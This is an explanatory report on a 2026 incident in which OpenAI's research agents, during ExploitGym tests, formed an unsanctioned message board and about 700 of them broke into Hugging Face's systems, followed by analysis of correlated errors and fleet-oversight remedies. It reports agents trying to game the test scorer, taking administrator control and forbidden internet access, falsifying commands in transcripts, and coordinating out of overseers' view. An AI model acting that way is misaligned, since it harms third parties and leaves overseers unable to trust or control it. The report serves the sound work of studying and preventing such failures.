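In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on this board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free computing worth about $400,000 and could remove non-public information from their report.

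One agent with a large budget soon became the group's orchestrator, though no person had appointed it. While it was active, it sent about 10 percent of all the board's assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. The agents also developed rules for holds, vetoes and ownership of shared work, but these rules sometimes failed. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. Another asked the others to leave a shared file alone and later found it overwritten.

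Most of this effort went into fooling the software that scored the test. The agents had found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was running no such check.

The agents turned to Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find records there showing how the scorer worked. After one agent found a way into the company's systems on 11 July, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. About 700 took part in the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task but considered it useful to the group.

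Someone supervising these agents one at a time could easily have missed what they were doing. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, and their runs might have looked like ordinary failures. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts also contained commands or results that agents had falsified, though only in small tests. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless the two accounts refer to different logs or runs.

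### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, a team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | Agents were still exchanging messages in June |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the agents' board | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
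| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | The investigation led to Hugging Face the next day |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring, which uses language models to sort security signals, flagged the intrusion. When the company published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

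On 20 July, seven days after the attack ended, OpenAI linked its agents to it when responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI announced the link on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported.

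Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. When OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, engineers had closed the flaw that gave agents administrator control, and the rebuild had erased the old messages. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating, or why it mattered. Within about a day, agents found another way to leave messages.

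OpenAI had trained its research model while an earlier board existed, and that training sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Rebuilding the store restored the software but did not remove the model's tendency to use such channels. This was the same mistake as restoring a database while the agent that damaged it is still running.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and removed the software store from the agents' environment. It is also adding separate layers of network protection, so that a single flaw should no longer let agents reach the internet. It now uses automated monitors to read agents' reasoning and actions in more of its training and testing. These changes are in addition to the wider pause in July.

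OpenAI will also add unauthorised coordination between agents, or between separate runs, to the warning signs that staff must report to more senior people. It is building tools to stop every run of a particular test or type of agent at once, and is clarifying who can order this. It also plans to train agents to resist manipulation through channels they can't verify.

OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and an alert only helps if someone acts on it. Staff had found the board in June and let the run continue, and the September alert did not lead to a prompt stop either. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

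### Copies that make the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without exchanging a message. Suppose a manager tells 50 copies of one model to delete the records of inactive customers, by which she means people who have closed their accounts. Among 50 employees, somebody would probably ask what she meant. But if one copy of the model takes "inactive" to mean anyone who hasn't bought anything for a year, the others are likely to do the same, and their agreement may make the mistake look like the obvious reading.

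About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on the same research model, and their mistaken idea about the scorer may be such an error. But they also passed the idea to each other through the board, so it is impossible to tell how many would have reached it separately.

Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. The study covered test questions and job application screening, so the 60 percent figure may not apply to agents that work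 for hours with software tools.

Correlated errors weaken any check in which agents review one another. If three agents are each wrong 10 percent of the time and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong in only 2.8 percent of cases, so a majority vote would catch most mistakes. If all three always make the same errors, the vote is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the company has paid for two extra agents without reducing its errors.

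The investigators at OpenAI also faced this risk. They had too many records to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the less active of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not make clear that an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description. Another model might have made the same error, but a model that took part in an incident is a poor choice to investigate it.

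### Fifty calls for help at once

A shared failure can overwhelm a supervisor whose average workload is light. Suppose she has 50 agents, and each needs her help once every 50 hours on average, for 5 minutes each time. If they fail independently, she gets about one call an hour, so she spends about 5 minutes of each hour helping agents and can answer most calls immediately.

Now suppose the agents all fail for the same reason, such as a service changing its password rules. The supervisor gets no calls for 50 hours and then gets 50 at once. She needs 250 minutes to help all the agents. The last one waits 245 minutes, or just over four hours, for her help, and the average wait is about two hours. Her average workload is the same as before, so a manager who looked only at that would see no difference.

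Hiring more people would be expensive, because the company would need nine supervisors to finish all 50 calls within half an hour, and they would have almost nothing to do the rest of the time. The supervisor would do better to recognise that the calls have one cause. If she can find it in 5 minutes and send a correction to every agent with one command, no agent has to wait four hours. She should test the correction on one agent first, because a bad correction would also reach all 50.

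Three calls for help within ten minutes are a good reason for a supervisor to pause similar agents and compare their problems before dealing with each one separately, because the calls may have a shared cause. If calls were independent and averaged one an hour, the chance of three or more in a given ten-minute period would be about 0.07 percent, or roughly once in 31 eight-hour working days. The rule doesn't catch agents that all misunderstand an instruction without detecting the error, since they don't call for help, so someone also has to check a sample of finished work.

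### What the remedies cost

Limiting which agents can message each other gives an error or a bad plan fewer ways to spread. Fifty agents that can all message one another form 1,225 pairs. If they can communicate only through an orchestrator, there are 50 links to monitor. But the orchestrator can become a bottleneck, and if it misinterprets a message, it can pass the error on to the whole fleet. With no communication at all, an agent that discovers a broken service can't warn the others. If the other 49 each lose ten minutes discovering it themselves, the fleet loses more than eight hours of work.

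Forbidding messages is not enough either, as the software store showed. Any place where one agent can write and another can read may be a channel, including files, databases and web pages. Giving each agent its own copy of a service closes that channel but uses more computing and stops the agents from sharing useful files. A company also can't control what happens outside its systems. Blycha and colleagues raise the possibility that agents from different organisations could cooperate unlawfully, for example by fixing prices.

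*Readable messages* let people find out what agents are planning. The agents on OpenAI's board mostly used English words, but they used so many abbreviations that the investigators found the messages hard to follow. A company could require agents to state the sender, the task and the request in a fixed form. Full sentences take longer to write and process, and a fixed form can leave out an unusual but important detail. Even if every message were readable, a person would need 175 hours to read the roughly 63,000 non-file messages on the board at ten seconds each, so automated monitors would have to read most of them.

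*Different models* can limit the number of agents that a single fault affects. If the supervisor's 50 agents are divided equally between two models and only one model fails, the last of the 25 affected agents waits two hours for help instead of four. But the company has to test both models, learn how they behave and repeat the work whenever either changes. If the second model gets 10 percent less done, the fleet loses 5 percent of its output. Using a different model only for review reduces these drawbacks and provides an independent check where it is most valuable. Even then, both models may make the same error. Some agents running GPT-5.6 Sol joined the attack too, but both models came from OpenAI, so this is weak evidence about mixing models from different companies.

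Hugging Face found another reason to keep a second model ready when it tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. Safeguards in the commercial models it started with blocked the work, so it had to run an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers.

*Staggered starts* are often the least wasteful protection against a bad instruction. The supervisor could start 5 agents, check their work after half an hour and then start the other 45. If the check revealed a misunderstanding, it would affect only 5 agents, which she could help in 25 minutes. Waiting would delay the job by up to half an hour and leave up to 22.5 hours of agent time unused, which may be too much for a short, urgent job. Staggering also reduces competition for test databases at the beginning of a job, but it doesn't protect against a service that fails later, when all 50 agents are using it.

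*Caps on creating agents* keep a fleet from growing too large for its supervisor to oversee. If one agent starts three others and each new agent starts three more, there are 121 agents after four rounds. Because a limit of three per agent does little to control the total, the company needs one limit for the whole job. The software that starts agents has to enforce it, because an agent can't be relied on to track all the agents that come from it.

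A cap on agents creating other agents slows down large jobs that could use more of them, and a badly designed cap can stop those jobs completely. If a job is limited to 50 agents and all 50 are waiting to start a helper, none of them can continue. The company could reserve a few places for helpers or make agents do the work themselves when no place is free. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had launched the tens of thousands of agents itself, so this kind of cap would not have made the fleet smaller. The people starting a fleet also need a limit, based on how many agents they could stop and investigate if all of them went wrong together.
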